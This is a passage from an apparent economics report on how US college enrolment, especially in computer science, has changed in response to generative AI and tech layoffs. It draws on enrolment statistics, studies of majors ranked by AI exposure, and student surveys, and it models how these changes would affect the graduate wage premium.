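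Enrolment in master's programmes fell by 3.7 percent in the first year of new limits on loans to graduate students. The drop hardly affects the relative supply of graduates, because people who skip a master's degree already have a bachelor's.

The number of school leavers has also begun to shrink. Lane, Falkenstern and Bransberger (2024) projected in *Knocking at the College Door* that it would peak at about 3.9 million in 2025 and fall by 13 percent by 2041. Combined with the figures in Rutgers University's *The Coming Decline in High School Graduate Counts, in 5 Charts*, this implies a drop of about 6 percent between 2025 and 2030, or just over 1 percent a year. Undergraduate enrolment among 18-year-olds fell by 0.7 percent in autumn 2026. If the number of school leavers fell at the average pace that year, the share going to college did not fall.

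Earlier figures for school leavers are just as steady. In the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *High School Benchmarks* (2026), the share going straight to college changed by less than 1 percentage point between the classes of 2024 and 2025 at every type of school. The national rate fell from 68 to 63 percent between 2014 and 2024 (Barshay, *Americans may have soured on college*, 2026), but it barely changed between 2023 and 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *College Enrollment and Work Activity of Recent High School and College Graduates*, 2025). Most of the fall therefore came too early for generative AI to explain it.

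Opinions about college have changed far more than students' behaviour. Barshay cites a poll in which 31 percent of Americans called a college education very important, down from 70 percent in 2013.

An ordinary response to lower graduate pay would be hard to see in these counts. The premium fell by 5.1 log points between 2022 and 2026. If η is 1, 40 percent of each generation used to take degrees, and students choose based on current wages, that fall would have cut the share to about 38.8 percent, or 3 percent fewer students. Spread over four years, that is less than 1 percent a year, smaller than the yearly fall in the number of school leavers.

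The counts do rule out a very strong response. If η were 15, as the tuition simulations by Heckman and colleagues imply, the share would have dropped to about 24 percent. More people study when jobs are scarce, as Barshay notes happened between 2008 and 2011, so a weak job market could hide part of the response, but it could hardly hide a fall that large.

### The fall in computing

In autumn 2025, undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at four-year colleges fell by 8.1 percent, to about 606,000, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). The preliminary figure for autumn 2026 is a 12.4 percent drop, with a similar drop at two-year colleges.

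A narrower count, limited to bachelor's degrees in computer science, rose from 148,886 students in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell 11 percent to 206,442 in 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). The 2025 figure was still 39 percent higher than in 2018.

These figures count everyone enrolled, so they understate the change among new students. If only the entering class had shrunk, it would have had to be about a third smaller than the class it replaced to reduce total enrolment in a four-year programme by 8 percent. The fall among new students is probably smaller than that, since some older students have also switched.

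Other technical and health subjects gained students. In spring 2026, four-year colleges added about 61,000 students in health and 41,000 in engineering. Data science and data analytics, which the federal government has classified as separate subjects since 2020, had grown to nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025. Some of the decline in computing probably reflects students moving to these related degrees.

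Others study computing alongside another subject. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a psychology student minoring in AI and universities adding AI courses for students of every subject. At Northwestern University, fewer new students are choosing to major in computer science, but the department is teaching more students from other subjects and wants to hire three more professors. The story has no national count of minors, so it can't show how much they offset the decline in majors, but it suggests that the supply of people with some computing skill has fallen by less than the number of majors.

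### Are students avoiding AI or just computing?

If students were avoiding AI in general, enrolment should fall in other exposed subjects too. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Goldman Sachs economists tested this. They looked up the jobs that recent graduates of more than 180 majors held in 2022–2024, then calculated for each major the average risk that AI would automate those jobs. In the 2025–26 academic year, enrolment fell by more than 10 percent in both computer science and computer programming, and rose by about 3 percent on average in health and engineering. The link between automation risk and enrolment was statistically significant, and no such link existed before 2024–25.

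*How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that enrolment in the fifth of subjects most exposed to AI was 8 percent higher than in 2017. But that comparison includes the computing boom before ChatGPT. Between 2024 and 2025, enrolment grew more slowly in more exposed subjects, though the estimate was 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

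The two analyses mainly differ over engineering. Eckhardt and Goldschlag count a task as exposed if AI can do it or help with it, which makes engineering highly exposed, so its growth offsets the fall in computing. Goldman Sachs scored the risk of displacement, which puts engineering among the safer subjects.

Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, compared enrolment in more and less exposed subjects within the same colleges, using records from about 1,000 institutions. The exposure score comes from course descriptions, not from graduates' jobs. Before ChatGPT, enrolment trends did not differ by exposure. By 2025–26, enrolment had fallen by 1.5 log points more for each additional standard deviation of exposure, relative to 2022–23.

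The effect is small, and English and computer science account for much of it. English was losing students long before ChatGPT. Computer science lost share for the first time in twenty years, while business, engineering, biology and skilled trades gained. AI may also attract some students to exposed subjects by making the coursework easier, which would hide part of the move away from those subjects. So far, there is strong evidence that students are moving away from computing, but only weak evidence that they are moving away from AI-exposed subjects in general.

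### AI or technology layoffs?

Technology companies began cutting jobs in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. If students need a few years to react, a fall in computing enrollment that starts in 2025 could be a response to either the job cuts or AI.

The subjects students chose suggest that layoffs at technology firms, more than AI, explain the move away from computing. Business and data science are exposed to AI but depended less on hiring by technology firms, and both grew. Students also turned away from computing after the dot-com crash at the start of the century, when AI was not a factor.

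The pace of the fall suggests that AI is a cause. Enrolment dropped faster in 2026 than in 2025, although the first layoffs had happened four years earlier. Over those four years, AI tools had taken on more and more of the coding that beginners used to do.

Hiring data have a similar problem. *You're (not) Hired* reports some evidence that hiring of young workers in exposed industries began to change well before ChatGPT, around the start of the pandemic. Computing would probably have lost some students even without AI, and AI has probably made the loss larger, but we can't tell from these sources how much of the fall AI caused.

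### What students say about AI and their plans

In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an education charity, surveyed 3,801 American students. Among bachelor's students, 42 percent said AI had led them to think at least a fair amount about changing their subject, as did 56 percent of associate degree students. Of all students, 16 percent said they had already changed subject because of AI.

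Nationally, 16 percent is about 2.6 million undergraduates. If all of them had left exposed subjects, enrolment in those subjects would have fallen far more than it did. Computing at four-year colleges, for example, lost about 53,000 students in autumn 2025. Many of the reported changes must have had little net effect on enrolment, because students moved in both directions or chose a similar subject. Some students may have had several reasons for changing and mentioned AI because the survey asked about it. The survey also used an opt-in online panel, which may not represent all students.

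Students' answers seem to partly reflect general worry. According to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), 70 percent of technology students had thought about changing majors, but so had 71 percent of students in vocational fields, where much of the work is harder to automate. Sixty percent of men had thought about it, compared with 38 percent of women.

Evidence from Europe shows even less effect. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey of computing students, 80 high-school pupils said whether generative AI had influenced their choice to study computing. About 11 percent reported a positive influence and 10 percent a negative one. The sample is small and excludes anyone who had already decided against computing because of AI.

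An experiment could separate the effect of AI from the effect of layoffs. Chuan (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, registered a plan to give about 1,500 undergraduates at a large state university information about how AI affects different occupations, and another 1,500 neutral information. Both groups face the same job market, so any difference in their later courses, majors and jobs would come from what they learned about AI. The experiment has not yet produced results.

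### Did earlier students choose subjects related to AI?

Among American bachelor's degrees awarded between 1990 and 2019, majors that teach people to build AI or work with it grew faster than others, according to Cao's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Labor Market Outcomes*. Cao identified these majors by matching terms from AI research with descriptions of majors. Majors that lead to jobs AI could take over grew relatively slowly, especially at elite universities.

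AI-related majors grew faster in Cao's period, when AI was mostly something that specialists built and demand for those specialists was rising. Computing now teaches students to build AI but also prepares them for programming work that AI can do. Its future is therefore less clear to students choosing a subject, which may explain its recent fall.

The result is also weak evidence that students were responding to AI. Many of the same majors grew because of the internet and the spread of computers. For most of those thirty years, AI could replace very few graduates, so the slow growth of the exposed majors must have had mostly other causes.

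### What does a change of subject do to the premium?

A shift between subjects affects the premium only by changing average graduate pay. Suppose 8 percent of graduates have computing degrees and earn $90,000, while other graduates earn about $66,000, for an overall average of $68,000. If a quarter of computing students choose other subjects and earn the usual pay there, average graduate pay falls by about $480, or 0.7 percent. But computing graduates also become scarcer, which raises their pay. In Palazzo's model, pay on a path rises by 0.35 percent when the number of workers on it falls by 1 percent, which would reduce the fall in the average to about 0.5 percent.

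The premium would therefore fall by about half a log point, a tenth of its drop since 2022, and only after forty years of graduates had made the new choice. Because the number of graduates hasn't changed, this fall would wrongly appear as weaker demand in the race model. The effect would be close to zero if most of the students moved to engineering, where pay is also high. If AI pushed computing pay below that of other subjects, students leaving computing would raise average graduate pay instead.

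Switching subjects helps individual students avoid a field with falling pay, but it leaves the total number of graduates unchanged. It therefore can't bring about the recovery in the graduate wage premium that follows when fewer people take degrees.

### When would a smaller entering class affect the premium?

Students who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030 at the normal pace. Many take longer, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Clearinghouse News*. Suppose that, beginning with the students who started in 2026, 38 percent of each generation take degrees instead of 40 percent. The table shows the effect on the graduate wage premium, in log points, if each graduating class replaces one fortieth of the workforce and later students don't react to the higher premium.

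| Year | Change in relative supply | Change in premium if σ = 1.6 | Change in premium if σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2035 | −1.3 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| 2040 | −2.3 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| 2050 | −4.4 | +2.7 | +1.1 |
| 2069 | −8.4 | +5.3 | +2.1 |

A fall in enrolment that began now would therefore have little effect on the graduate wage premium over the next ten years, even though people who skip university would start work before 2030.

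The change will affect computing sooner because students already in college can switch subjects. The number of new computing graduates should begin to fall within a year or two, which would reduce competition for junior jobs. Aaron Reed, who runs Neumont University in Utah, told MarketWatch that falling enrolment and renewed demand could eventually create a shortage. That would follow the cobweb model, but only if employers still want beginners when the smaller classes graduate.
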